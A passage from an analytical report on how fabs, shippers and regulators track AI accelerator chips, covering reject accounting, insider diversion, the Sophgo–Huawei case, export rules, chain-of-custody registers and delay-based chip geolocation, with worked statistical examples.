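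Customers return chips that fail in their servers, sometimes months after shipment, and often get replacements. The plant has to record each returned chip as received again, under its original number. Otherwise the chip sits on the premises without appearing in any balance, and nobody will notice if it disappears. This is a greater concern for accelerators than for rejected dies, because a returned accelerator is a finished product and may have only a minor fault, or none.

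Engineers can also change what counts as a reject. A processor with a few faulty cores may be good enough for a cheaper version of the product. If the company relaxes its limits and 60 of the 480 rejects become saleable, the lot has 1,180 good dies and 420 rejects. The total is unchanged, but the record should show who approved the change, and that person should not be the one who keeps the reject store.

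### What nuclear accounting does differently

Nuclear plants are a natural comparison because they have kept careful accounts of dangerous material for decades. They can count fuel rods individually, as factories count chips, but they have to measure powders and liquids. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition of a batch, a portion of nuclear material handled as a unit for accounting, covers both bulk material and separate items.

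Measurement always involves some error. Suppose a plant receives 400 one-kilogram batches of uranium powder and later ships 400 batches of the same size. If each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 gram, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of

1 g × √800 ≈ 28 grams

The books almost never balance exactly, even if nobody steals anything. The European Nuclear Society's *Material unaccounted for* defines its title term as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. A scale that reads half a gram too high for every incoming batch would add 200 grams to this difference over 400 batches.

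The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023), which sets rules for American government facilities, treats item counts and measurements separately. Staff must investigate any discrepancy in the number of items in a shipment. They evaluate differences between the sender's and receiver's measurements statistically, and must investigate further if the differences are significant.

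If the plant in the example investigates only differences of more than two standard deviations, or about 57 grams, it would usually miss a single loss of 20 grams. Repeated losses are easier to find because they add up faster than the random error. Over twelve periods, losses of 20 grams each total 240 grams, while the standard deviation grows to only about 98 grams (28.3 × √12). This is why the department also requires facilities to analyse trends in these differences.

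A chip plant has a great advantage here because it can expect its count to match its records exactly. If one die out of 1,600 is missing, the discrepancy is real and can't be put down to measurement error. But a count proves only that the right number of objects is there. To confirm that nuclear material is present, staff normally have to measure a property of the material itself, although weighing a container is enough if it has stayed sealed and under surveillance. For packaged chips, the closest equivalent is to read the unique number that many processors store in their circuits. A rejected bare die may not work well enough for its number to be read, so the plant has to rely on the die's position on the wafer or on an unbroken seal.

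| | Counting chips | Measuring bulk nuclear material |
|---|---|---|
| Expected difference | Zero | Some measurement error |
| Smallest loss it can show | One piece | A loss clearly larger than the error |
| What it can miss | A substituted piece | A small loss, especially if it happens once |

Nuclear facilities can also detect stolen uranium or plutonium at the exit from its radiation. The U.S. Department of Energy requires routine searches of all people, vehicles and hand-carried items that leave the protected zones around its most sensitive material, with detectors for metal and nuclear material. Silicon gives off no such radiation, so a chip plant depends more heavily on its count.

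Three of the department's rules would be easy to adopt in a chip plant. Staff must review every adjustment to the inventory and base it on a measurement or another sound technical reason, which would end the careless use of "lost in machine". When material moves between two areas, the same custodian normally cannot be responsible for both. At facilities with the most sensitive material, the accounting department must be independent of the people who run production. In a fab, a production manager whose bonus depends on yield would therefore not control the count of rejects.

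These rules address a weakness in both industries' records, whose entries can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose two employees sign for 450 destroyed rejects after reading the number from a screen, without counting the tray. The balance comes to zero whether the tray held 450 dies or 440. The Department of Energy requires its accounting systems to detect falsified data, but software can only compare one entry with another. To find the missing ten dies, the plant needs evidence from outside the record, such as camera footage, an odd pattern in the yields or an inspector's count of the tray before it reaches the shredder.

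## How insiders can divert chips and what reveals it

Diversion means moving chips or wafers out of their authorised path to someone with no right to hold them. To hide a missing piece from a careful count, an insider also needs a false entry explaining where it went, which will usually contradict a record that someone else keeps.

### Where pieces can leave the authorised path

| Route | Who would have to cooperate | Record that would conflict | Main control |
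|---|---|---|---|
| Good parts recorded as rejects | Someone who can change test results and someone who handles rejects | The tester's original log | Segregation of duties; retesting of rejects |
| Rejects recorded as destroyed | Everyone who signs the destruction record | The count just before destruction; camera footage | Two-person rule; independent destruction |
| Unrecorded extra production | An MES administrator and staff at many machines | Purchases of blank wafers; machine counters | A comparison of materials with output by another department |
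| Samples that never return | The borrower and whoever closes the record | The list of samples out; the remains after analysis | Someone other than the borrower closes the record |
| Altered shipments | Shipping or purchasing staff, often with an outside partner | The customer's own order and receipt | Segregation of duties between ordering, packing and payment |

False rejects are hard to spot because every lot contains hundreds of real ones. The tester's original log is the best evidence, as long as the people who run the tester cannot edit it. ENISA recommends separating development, production, testing, quality assurance and security, but only "where appropriate", so a site can argue for an exception. Small plants will often want one, since the engineer who sets the test limits may also be the only person able to judge doubtful results. Such a plant can send every test log straight to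 the customer, who is paying for the wafers and so has good reason to ask why dies failed.

To steal a rejected chip on its way to destruction, an insider needs the witnesses to sign for a chip they never saw enter the shredder. Hiring an outside firm to do the shredding means that its workers handle the rejects too. Choosing a witness who does not report to the production manager is more useful. ENISA also recommends naming an owner for every asset at every stage of production. The owner can delegate the work but remains responsible for protecting the asset. Naming an owner is especially helpful for rejects, because production staff have little reason to care about a chip once it has failed.

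Unrecorded production is much harder to hide in an advanced fab, because the MES follows each lot through every step, but auditors who check only the lots in the MES could still miss an extra one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a similar problem in nuclear inspections, where a system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A fab can reduce this risk by checking what goes in as well as what comes out. If it buys 100,000 blank wafers in a quarter and can account for only 99,000 as started, broken or in stock, it needs to trace the other 1,000.

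Serial numbers can make a chip produced outside a customer's order less useful. At UTAC's Singapore plant, the customer controls the server that holds the devices' serial numbers, and UTAC provides an isolated network and physical protection for it. A surplus chip would have no number from the customer. This helps only if somebody checks the number later, for instance when a buyer sends the chip in for repair.

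An engineer who borrows a sample can divert it without an accomplice if they can also close its record. When samples go to a customer, the quality department should confirm their arrival directly with the customer's engineers rather than rely on the salesperson who requested them.

Altered shipments often involve someone outside the company. According to Fortune's *Former Apple employee pleads guilty to scamming tech giant* (2022), a buyer in Apple's service supply chain admitted to defrauding the company of more than $17 million over seven years. He took kickbacks, inflated invoices, stole parts and made Apple pay for things it never received. In one scheme, he had Apple's components sent to a vendor's warehouse, where they were repackaged and sold back to Apple.

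Comparing orders with invoices is a standard defence against this kind of fraud, but it fails when the buyer and the vendor work together, because their documents will agree. An independent count at the receiving dock would have exposed the goods that never arrived, but not the components that Apple bought twice, because those were delivered. Only serial numbers, if the components had them, could have shown that Apple already owned them.

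### Finding an accomplice

Most of these controls work by forcing a thief to ask for help, which is risky. Suppose that 30% of the colleagues a thief might approach would agree, 50% would report the approach and 20% would refuse but say nothing. After a silent refusal, the thief can try someone else. The chance of finding one accomplice before anyone reports the attempt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 38%

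If the theft needs two accomplices, the chance falls to about 14%, and with three, to about 5%. These percentages are invented, and 30% is surely too high for most workplaces. They also assume that the thief approaches people roughly at random, but thieves will turn to relatives and old friends, who are more likely to agree and less likely to report them. A manager may not need to persuade anyone, because junior staff will sign what they are told to.

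Rotating the witnesses makes it harder for friends to collude. If 12 people are qualified to witness destruction and a computer picks two at random each week, there are 66 possible pairs, so two particular friends would be on duty together once every 66 weeks on average. If the same two people always do the job, a thief among them can defeat the control every week by recruiting the other.

Rotation requires training twelve people, and an occasional witness may be worse at noticing that a tray looks wrong than someone who sees one every week. The fab can instead keep one experienced person in the job for a few months and choose only the second at random.

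The two-person rule probably fails more often because the witness is bored than because the witness has been bribed. A witness who signs without looking can help a thief as much as an accomplice would, without the thief having to risk recruiting one. Having each person count separately and write down a number before seeing the other's makes it harder to sign without looking, though the second person can still skip the count if a screen displays the expected number.

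### A theft hidden in the yield

Statistics can reveal false rejects, but they work much less well than a simple calculation suggests. Take the lot with 1,600 dies and a yield of 70%. If every die passes or fails independently of the others, the number of good dies varies from lot to lot with a standard deviation of

√(1,600 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 18

Someone who records 16 good dies as rejects lowers the lot's yield from 70% to 69%. That drop is within one standard deviation, so the lot looks normal.

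Over 100 lots, the same practice removes 1,600 dies, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to

√(160,000 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 183

The loss is now almost nine standard deviations, which chance would practically never produce. An analyst who added up the losses across lots could have seen a loss of three standard deviations after the twelfth lot.

Unfortunately, dies do not fail independently. A scratch crosses several neighbouring dies, and a badly adjusted machine can damage a whole wafer or lot. Real yields therefore vary more than the formula predicts. If the standard deviation between lots is 3 percentage points, or 48 dies, the total for 100 lots has a standard deviation of

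48 × √100 = 480

The missing 1,600 dies are then a little over three standard deviations. That should still prompt an investigation, but it is no longer overwhelming.

The lots are not independent of each other either. They pass through the same machines, and a worn part or a new batch of chemicals can affect all of them for weeks. Suppose that such shared causes move the average yield with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Over 160,000 dies, this amounts to 3,200 dies, and adding more lots from the same period does not average it away. Together with the variation between lots, the standard deviation is

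√(480² + 3,200²) ≈ 3,236

The theft now amounts to only half a standard deviation. The 2 and 3 percentage points are invented, and each fab would have to measure its own values, but some correction of this kind is always necessary.

Steady theft also lowers the yield that the fab regards as normal. If the theft began with the first lot of a new product, the records have always shown a yield of 69%, and comparing this month with last month won't reveal it. Theft that began later should cause a drop, but the yield of a new process usually rises for months as engineers solve problems, so a lost percentage point may just look like slower progress.

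Comparing lots from the same period gets around the shared causes. Suppose one shift falsely rejects 1% of its dies and another does not, and each handles 50 lots. With 3 percentage points of variation between lots, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

3 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.6 percentage points

A gap of one point is then 1.7 standard deviations, too little to act on. With 200 lots from each shift, it would be 3.3 standard deviations. Even then, the fab should first check whether the two shifts used different testers, which is a much more likely cause than theft.

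Retesting rejects gives a more direct answer. With 16 good dies among them, the lot's rejects number 496, and 3.2% of them would pass a second test. If the quality department picks 20 at random from each of five lots, the chance that it finds at least one good die is

1 − (1 − 16/496)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

One good die among the rejects is weak evidence of theft, though, because some rejects pass a retest simply because a probe made poor contact the first time. If this happens to 2% of rejects, a sample of 1,000 from 50 lots without theft would contain about 20 that pass, give or take 4. With the theft, it would contain about 52. The fab therefore has to know its normal pass rate on retest before it can recognise an abnormal one, and it should measure it on lots it has good reason to trust.

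Retesting checks that the rejects really are rejects, but the plant also needs to count them. If the thief has already taken the 16 dies, a retest of the remaining rejects will find nothing suspicious, though the tray will hold 480 pieces when the record shows 496. Both checks can fail if someone replaces the stolen dies with worthless ones from elsewhere. ENISA lists the intentional exchange of products or parts as a threat alongside theft, and the plant can guard against it by sampling rejects while they are still in their places on the wafer.

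Nuclear inspectors follow the same principle. As Baker explains, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and international inspectors regularly verify these accounts, largely through their own on-site measurements. A fab that judges its yield only by its own past yield lacks this independent check.

The fab has a commercial reason to look for such losses even if no one suspects theft. At $17,000 per wafer, the 100 lots cost $42.5 million, and the 1,600 missing dies account for about $600,000 of that. Yield engineers will look first for a faulty machine, so someone should tell the security department if they cannot find one.

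### Documented thefts of hardware

A testing engineer at the data-storage company EMC pleaded guilty to taking goods worth $930,000 from its North Carolina factory, according to ITPro's *EMC engineer steals $1 million of tech gear*. He carried the equipment out in a small bag and sold it online under a false name.

A small bag suggests many trips. If each one was worth $10,000, he needed 93. Under the random exit searches calculated earlier, which give a 2.5% chance of catching someone on any one day, the chance of catching him at least once would have been

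1 − 0.975⁹³ ≈ 91%

At $100,000 a trip, he would have needed only ten trips, and the chance would have been 22%. Finished accelerators are closer to this case than most storage equipment is, because one bag can hold so much value.

Chips have also disappeared from companies that build servers and their power supplies, though not necessarily through insiders. Taipei Times (2025) reports that a Taiwanese court sentenced a 31-year-old man to six months for attempted theft at Delta Electronics, a maker of power supplies. He had broken into a Delta plant in May 2024 and fled when employees spotted him. It was his third sentence on a similar charge in five months, after a suspended sentence for stealing chips from Delta and 30 months for stealing chips from Quanta Computer, a large server maker. Because the failed attempt was a burglary, it is evidence about physical barriers and staff alertness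 rather than controls on people with authorized access.

None of these cases took place at an advanced logic fab, the kind that makes processors, and no case of an employee diverting wafers or chips from such a fab is as well known as the TSMC document thefts. Such diversion may still have happened. A local court could try it as ordinary theft, without the attention a national-security trial attracts, or the company could settle it without going to court.

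How much does the lack of a well-known case tell us? Imagine 20 advanced fabs observed for ten years, or 200 fab-years, without a single public case. If every theft became public, a rate above 1.5% per fab per year would be unlikely, because it would lead us to expect three cases or more, and the chance of then seeing none is at most about 5%. But if only one theft in 20 became public, the same silence would be compatible with a rate of

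3 / (200 × 0.05) = 30%

That would mean a theft at almost one in three fabs each year. So we can't conclude much from the lack of reported thefts, because we don't know how often companies report them.

Theft of bare dies is probably rare, since they are hard to resell and few people handle them. An engineer who wants money from a competitor can instead offer process knowledge, which the competitor can use immediately. But a plant that does not count its rejects would not know if some were missing, and it might attribute a shortage of good dies to low yield.

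Finished accelerators are more tempting to steal, but the company that owns them will eventually notice that units it paid for are missing. Thefts at packaging plants and server makers are therefore less likely to go unnoticed, though they may well go unreported. Insurance claims would probably be a better source on these thefts than court records, but insurers rarely publish them in enough detail. Chip designers could also check the serial numbers of chips sent in for repair against their sales records, and publish how many of these they never sold.

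### Sophgo, Huawei and the false customer

The largest known diversion of TSMC's chips did not require theft by anyone inside a fab. The United States has banned the export of advanced chips to Huawei since 2020. The House Select Committee on China (2026) states that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered about $500 million of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo has denied any connection and, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*, says it gave TSMC evidence that it had nothing to do with the Huawei investigation.

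These dies would have looked like any other delivery at the loading dock. They had an order, lot numbers and shipping papers, and they were correctly counted as shipped in the inventory. A guard who opened every box would have found what was on the packing list. The alleged lie was about who would use the dies, which nobody can check by counting or searching.

The evidence came from finished products. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC then stopped shipments to Sophgo, as reported in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). A year later, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, along with parts from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in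 Top AI Chips* (2025). A teardown can identify a chip's manufacturer, but it requires a finished product, so it happens only after the chips have reached an unauthorized user.

Nobody has published an official count of the dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million that matched Sophgo's design. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* reports enough for about a million two-die processors, or about two million dies. The House committee refers to "millions".

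These figures roughly fit the $500 million. Assuming TSMC charged $10,000 per wafer for this older 7-nanometre process, the money would have bought 50,000 wafers. Two million good dies would then mean 40 per wafer, and three million would mean 60. A wafer has room for 64 dies as large as those in Nvidia's B200, so 40 is plausible, while 60 would require a smaller die or a very high yield. The estimates may share sources, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

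An insider could hardly divert three million chips. Someone who took 16 dies from every lot would have to steal from 187,500 lots, or 4.7 million wafers, which is almost a third of what TSMC ships in a year. A government that wants to keep accelerators from a foreign company should therefore worry more about false customers than about theft by insiders, even though a fab's security department spends most of its time on insiders.

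Claims Journal reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more for the failure. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, which would be $1 billion on transactions worth $500 million. For comparison, in 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million over sales to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion, or about 27% of their value. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China still described TSMC's penalty as "potential", and no settlement has become public since.

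This method is older than the AI boom. The US Department of Justice's *Electrical Engineer Convicted of Conspiring to Illegally Export to China Semiconductor Chips* describes a scheme to obtain chips with military uses and export them to China without a licence. According to The Next Web (2019), the engineer's co-defendant posed as a customer who wanted custom chips for use only in the United States. The American manufacturer gave the pair access to its computer system on that basis and filled the order, and the chips went to a company in Chengdu.

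### Checking the customer

The US Bureau of Industry and Security responded to the Sophgo case in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Before the rule, a front company could lie about a chip's specifications and final user. Foundries (contract chipmakers such as TSMC) and packaging companies have since had to presume that any logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. They need an export licence unless they can show that an exception applies.

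The rule soon ran into a legal problem because it relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the broader AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that this had removed the requirement that made the foundry rule effective. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, saw an ambiguity that BIS needed to clear up. He added that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow the rule. In June, Nellis (2026) reported in *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* that two other senators had asked BIS to deal with orders from overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

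BIS tightened the system on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Previously, TSMC could decide for itself whether certain Chinese designs fell outside the controls, based on their computing power and other technical features. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the company can no longer do this for the affected customers.

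TSMC has reportedly halted Chinese chip designers' orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtain US licences. It generally limits designers without licences to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The restrictions also hurt designers who never lied, since some Chinese companies were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the halt.

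The new guidance makes TSMC look more closely at where customers operate, who owns them, who packages their chips and which routes the shipments take. It covers orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in other countries, including Taiwan and the United States. These checks should catch a front company whose Chinese owner appears in a public register, but they are less likely to catch one with a real office, shareholders who raise no suspicion and a hidden arrangement to pass the chips on.

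A foundry can make such an arrangement harder to hide by asking what will happen to the dies. A customer who orders millions of accelerator dies also needs memory, packaging and circuit boards for them, and data centres that want the finished machines. A salesperson can ask for the names of these suppliers and data centres and call a few of them. But sales staff are usually paid to win orders, so someone whose bonus does not depend on the sale should decide whether to accept a doubtful customer.

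## Tracking chips from the loading dock to the data centre

Chips ordered from a foundry pass through several companies, and often several countries, before anyone switches them on. The fab's guards and cameras protect the chips only as far as the loading dock. After that, the sender, the carrier and the receiver have to rely on each other's records.

### At the dock

A loading dock is hard to secure because outsiders have to come there every day. Version 1.1 of ENISA's rulebook requires a layout that keeps carriers' staff out of the rest of the premises. It also recommends that drivers stay in the loading area and out of the warehouse, so the plant's own staff have to bring the goods out.

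ENISA also recommends an interlock, which keeps the outer door locked while the inner one is open, so there is never an open path from the truck into the building. This slows loading. If each pallet takes an extra 40 seconds and a truck holds 30 pallets, loading takes 20 minutes longer, and staff who are behind schedule may wedge a door open. Contact sensors on both doors will show this if someone reads the log.

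A thief may also arrive with a suitable truck and convincing papers. To prevent this, ENISA recommends keeping a list of approved drivers, with names, photographs and signatures, and of approved trucks, with makes and licence plates. The list is most likely to fail when the regular driver is ill and the carrier sends a replacement. The dock supervisor should then call the carrier on a number already on file, not one the driver offers.

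Cameras at the dock are compulsory unless the site can justify another solution, and the pictures must be clear enough to show any unintended loading or unloading. They mainly guard against the plant's own staff, who might add a box to a legitimate load. A dock that loads 50 trucks a day for 20 minutes each produces almost 17 hours of relevant footage, which nobody will watch in full. Checking two trucks chosen at random takes 40 minutes, and the reviewer only has to count the boxes and compare the total with the shipping papers.

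### A protected shipment

To protect a shipment, the sender seals the boxes and then gives the receiver the number of boxes, the seal numbers, the number of pieces, the route and schedule, the driver's name and the truck's licence plate. ENISA recommends encrypting this information, since a thief could use it to intercept the truck. The sender should also send it separately from the goods, so that someone who opens a box in transit and replaces the packing list cannot also change the receiver's copy of the details.

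The seal number should be unpredictable, so nobody can prepare a matching seal in advance. If the sender picks numbers at random from a million possibilities, a thief who has made 100 false seals has a 1 in 10,000 chance of holding the right one. Once the box leaves, anyone near it can read the number, so the protection depends on how much time they have alone with it. This is a good reason to drive straight to the destination, with no other cargo and no stop at a freight hub.

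ENISA's rulebook requires shipments to be protected against theft and tampering in a way that lets the receiver detect either one. It describes a typical road transport as having two people on board, a locked cargo area, a mobile phone and satellite tracking, with the vehicle never left unattended. These measures, along with unpredictable seal numbers and direct transport, are only examples, so a site could comply with one driver if the container were secure enough.

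For accelerators, the second person is cheap. Suppose a truck carries 40 eight-accelerator systems worth $600,000 each, and a second driver costs $400 for the day:

$400 / (40 × $600,000) = 1/60,000

The expense pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the load by more than 1 in 60,000.

A more basic weakness of satellite tracking is that it locates only the tracker. If the device is in the cab, it will show a normal journey even if someone has emptied the back of the truck. A truck travelling at 80 km/h also covers almost 7 km between reports if the tracker sends one every five minutes. Control room staff should therefore know where the route has tunnels and treat any other long gap in reports as an alarm. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had also used trackers, secretly placing them in some shipments of AI servers to find out which ones ended up in China.

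The receiver must check the goods promptly and confirm their condition to the sender. Counting right away, by piece as well as by box, makes a dispute about where a loss happened less likely.

ENISA makes an exception for products that can already protect themselves, as long as the receiver can be certain where the shipment came from. This is reasonable for smart-card chips, whose secrets may stay safe even if the chips are stolen, but it would be a poor rule for accelerators, because the hardware itself is worth stealing.

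### Identifying a single chip

Someone has to identify each chip to rule out a swap, because a receiver who only counts 100 accelerators can't tell whether they are the same 100 that left the factory.

| Identifier | What copying or removing it would take | What a match proves |
|---|---|---|
| Marking on the package | Ordinary tools for marking or relabelling | The package carries the expected text |
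| Serial number on a label or in rewritable memory | Knowledge of one genuine number; a new label or altered memory | Whoever supplied the number knew a genuine one |
| Secret key fused into the silicon | Extracting the key in a laboratory or through a security flaw | The reply came from something that holds the key |
| Physically unclonable function | Learning the chip's responses, or altering another chip to imitate them | The silicon is very probably the piece that the factory measured |

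Markings and serial numbers are good enough for warehouse work, where most mistakes are accidental, but they can be copied. Two chips with the same number will be noticed only if someone compares the records from the places where each chip appears. Server serial numbers can also mislead, because a technician may have moved the accelerators to another machine during a repair. Records should therefore identify each accelerator as well as the server.

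A fused identity is harder to change because the factory permanently alters some of the chip's tiny fuses during testing, storing a number that software cannot reset. If the chip just reports this number, anyone who has seen it can repeat it. A stronger method is to store a secret key. A checker sends the chip a new random number, and the chip uses the key to produce a signature, a reply that only a holder of the key can compute. The checker tests the signature with the matching public key from the factory's records. A recorded reply cannot be reused because the random number is different each time.

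A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a fingerprint that comes from small variations in manufacturing. One common type uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Each cell has two nearly identical halves, and slight differences between their transistors usually determine its value, so not even the factory chooses the pattern.

The pattern is a little different each time, so the checker has to accept an imperfect match. Suppose a PUF has 256 cells and 5% of them change between readings. Two readings of the same chip then differ in about

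256 × 0.05 ≈ 13 cells

The cells of two different chips match only by chance, so about 128 of them differ, with a standard deviation of 8. If the checker accepts fewer than 64 differences, a different chip would have to fall more than eight standard deviations below the average to pass. The genuine chip would practically never fail, unless heat or age made its cells far less stable.

The term "unclonable" is somewhat overstated. In 2013, Helfmeier and colleagues in Berlin used a focused ion beam to alter a chip until its memory started up in the same pattern as another chip's. This requires an expensive laboratory and would be impractical for disguising ten thousand accelerators, but it could be worthwhile for a single chip that protects something valuable.

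A stolen accelerator passes all of these tests because it is genuine. Identifying a chip helps to find stolen ones only when someone can check its identity against a record of who should have it.

### Who records what

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building such a record in stages. It would begin with unique identities and a registry for the most advanced chips, then add a chain of custody and random audits, and later add security features on the chips. The chain of custody shows who was responsible for a chip at each moment. The next table gives one way to set up the chain.

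| Handover | Sender records | Receiver confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Fab to packaging plant | Lot, wafer codes, good dies and rejects on each wafer | Seals, wafer codes and wafer maps |
| Packaging plant to server builder | Identity of each working accelerator | Identity of each accelerator, read from the chip |
| Server builder to buyer | Server number and the accelerators inside | The same numbers, after opening the boxes |
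| Buyer to data centre | Address and owner | Rack position and first signed reply |
| Data centre to repair, resale or scrap | Reason and destination | Arrival, new owner or destruction |

A simple rule for missing chips would be to hold the last company that confirmed receipt responsible until the next one confirms. If a server builder ships 100 servers and the buyer confirms 99, the builder is responsible for the missing one and can then pursue its carrier. If the buyer signs for 100 without opening the boxes, the buyer is responsible for any loss. This gives each company a reason to count before it signs and to press the next company to sign quickly. As in the Apple fraud, the rule fails if people at two neighbouring companies work together.

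Small error rates become a serious problem at the scale of the whole industry. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each goes through six handovers and staff get 0.1% of the entries wrong, the register will contain

20,200,000 × 6 × 0.001 ≈ 121,000 errors

A smuggler's false entry could go unnoticed for a long time among accidental errors in the records. Companies can avoid many of these errors by having machines read the chips' identities, but someone still has to investigate the rest.

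Nobody has a complete register of these chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not necessarily reveal which building it is in.

New chips would be much easier to register, because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that accelerators need and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use. They conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may well be harder. Belfield similarly notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while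 each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59.

### A false first entry

The register depends most heavily on its first entry, because all later ones refer back to it. The earlier lot produced 448 working accelerators and 112 failed packages. If an insider at the packaging plant registered 446 as working and recorded 114 as failed, the server builder and then the buyer would each receive 446. All the handovers would match, even though two working accelerators were missing from the register.

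A comparison with purchases would not find them either, since failed packages use as many dies and as much memory as working ones. Counting the 114 rejects before they are destroyed could. Another safeguard is to create identities outside the plant. If the chip designer's server issues a key only after a successful final test, and records it at the same moment, the designer will have 448 keys on its list but only 446 accelerators in the register.

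Software that prevents anyone from changing old entries does not solve this problem, because the first entry may be false.

A repair request may still expose the two accelerators, but possibly years after the insider has left.

### Smuggling after the sale

In the best-known smuggling cases, the chips left the factory properly and went to a buyer who had paid for them. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export Nvidia H100 and H200 accelerators. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth between October 2024 and May 2025. In related charges, prosecutors alleged that buyers had falsely said the goods were for customers in the United States or other permitted countries, that workers at American warehouses had then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented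 company, and that the shipping papers had described the accelerators as ordinary computer parts.

At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 accelerators. The new labels could fool a customs officer who looked at the boxes, but not someone who read the chips' own identities. Customs officers have neither the equipment nor the time to power up accelerators at a port, so that check would have to happen elsewhere.

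A larger case followed in March 2026. The Russian state news outlet Sputnik (2026), relaying a report by the American broadcaster NBC, puts the value of the servers and other AI technology allegedly diverted to China at $2.5 billion, and says that three people face charges. If all of that money had gone on servers at $600,000 each, it would have bought

$2,500,000,000 / $600,000 ≈ 4,200 servers

That is more than 33,000 accelerators. The prosecutors also alleged that the group had put non-working dummy servers where auditors would count them. The allegations are unproven, but they describe the weakness of counting servers only from the outside. An empty case with the right shape and label could pass such a count, even though it could not produce a signed reply from eight accelerators.

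As with Sophgo's orders, the supplier's records would have looked normal in both cases. Tracking failed at the handover after the sale, and the supplier had no reliable record of that handover.

### Locating a chip by its reply

A chip can help prove its location by responding quickly to a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and returns it. The landmark then checks the signature and records how long the exchange took.

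Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most half of that travelling in one direction:

200 km/ms × (10 ms / 2) = 1,000 km

The chip must therefore be within about 1,000 km of the landmark. It may be much closer, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to compute the signature.

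Someone can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The maximum possible distance depends on the type of connection, because radio links and some newer hollow-core fibres carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond. A cautious checker who cannot rule these out has to allow for 1,500 km instead of 1,000 km.

This check is more useful when the landmark is far from the places it needs to rule out. The nearest part of China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland even on the cautious assumption. Taipei is less than 200 km from the mainland coast, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule out the mainland, or under about 1.2 milliseconds on the cautious assumption. Processing in the chip alone could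 take that long. The checker can narrow down a chip's location by placing landmarks close to the approved data centres, or by using several landmarks and finding where their circles overlap.

Congestion causes slow replies even from honest chips, but the checker can try again and keep only the fastest result. If each attempt has a 10% chance of meeting no delay on the network, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts does so is

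1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

Researchers have tested the principle on ordinary internet computers for more than twenty years. In 2004 Gueye and colleagues used the delays to several landmarks to locate computers whose owners had no reason to hide them, with a median error below 25 km in Western Europe and below 100 km in the United States. In 2010 Gill and colleagues studied attempts to disguise a computer's location and found that its owner could shift its apparent position by adding delays. Against simple location methods, the owner had little control over where the computer would seem to be, and the attempt tended to show as an unusually large area of possible locations. These results are encouraging, but they do not establish how well the method would work for accelerators held by smugglers.

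The main security problem, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), is that someone could extract the chip's secret key and use it to give the chip a false location. An ordinary computer in the approved data centre could then answer on behalf of an accelerator in another country. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method. They set a high standard because they assume the cheat is a well-equipped state, but a smuggler who wants to resell 500 accelerators may not have a laboratory that can extract 500 keys.

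A smuggler can also keep the chips offline. The landmark then receives no reply, which does not reveal where they are. If a register identifies the owner, investigators can ask the owner to get the chips to reply again, show them to an inspector or explain their absence. Many chips will miss checks for innocent reasons. If one million exported accelerators face a monthly check and 0.1% miss it because of repairs or network faults, investigators will have 1,000 chips to follow up every month.

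A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A company in China can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, and every signed reply will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia.

### Nvidia's position

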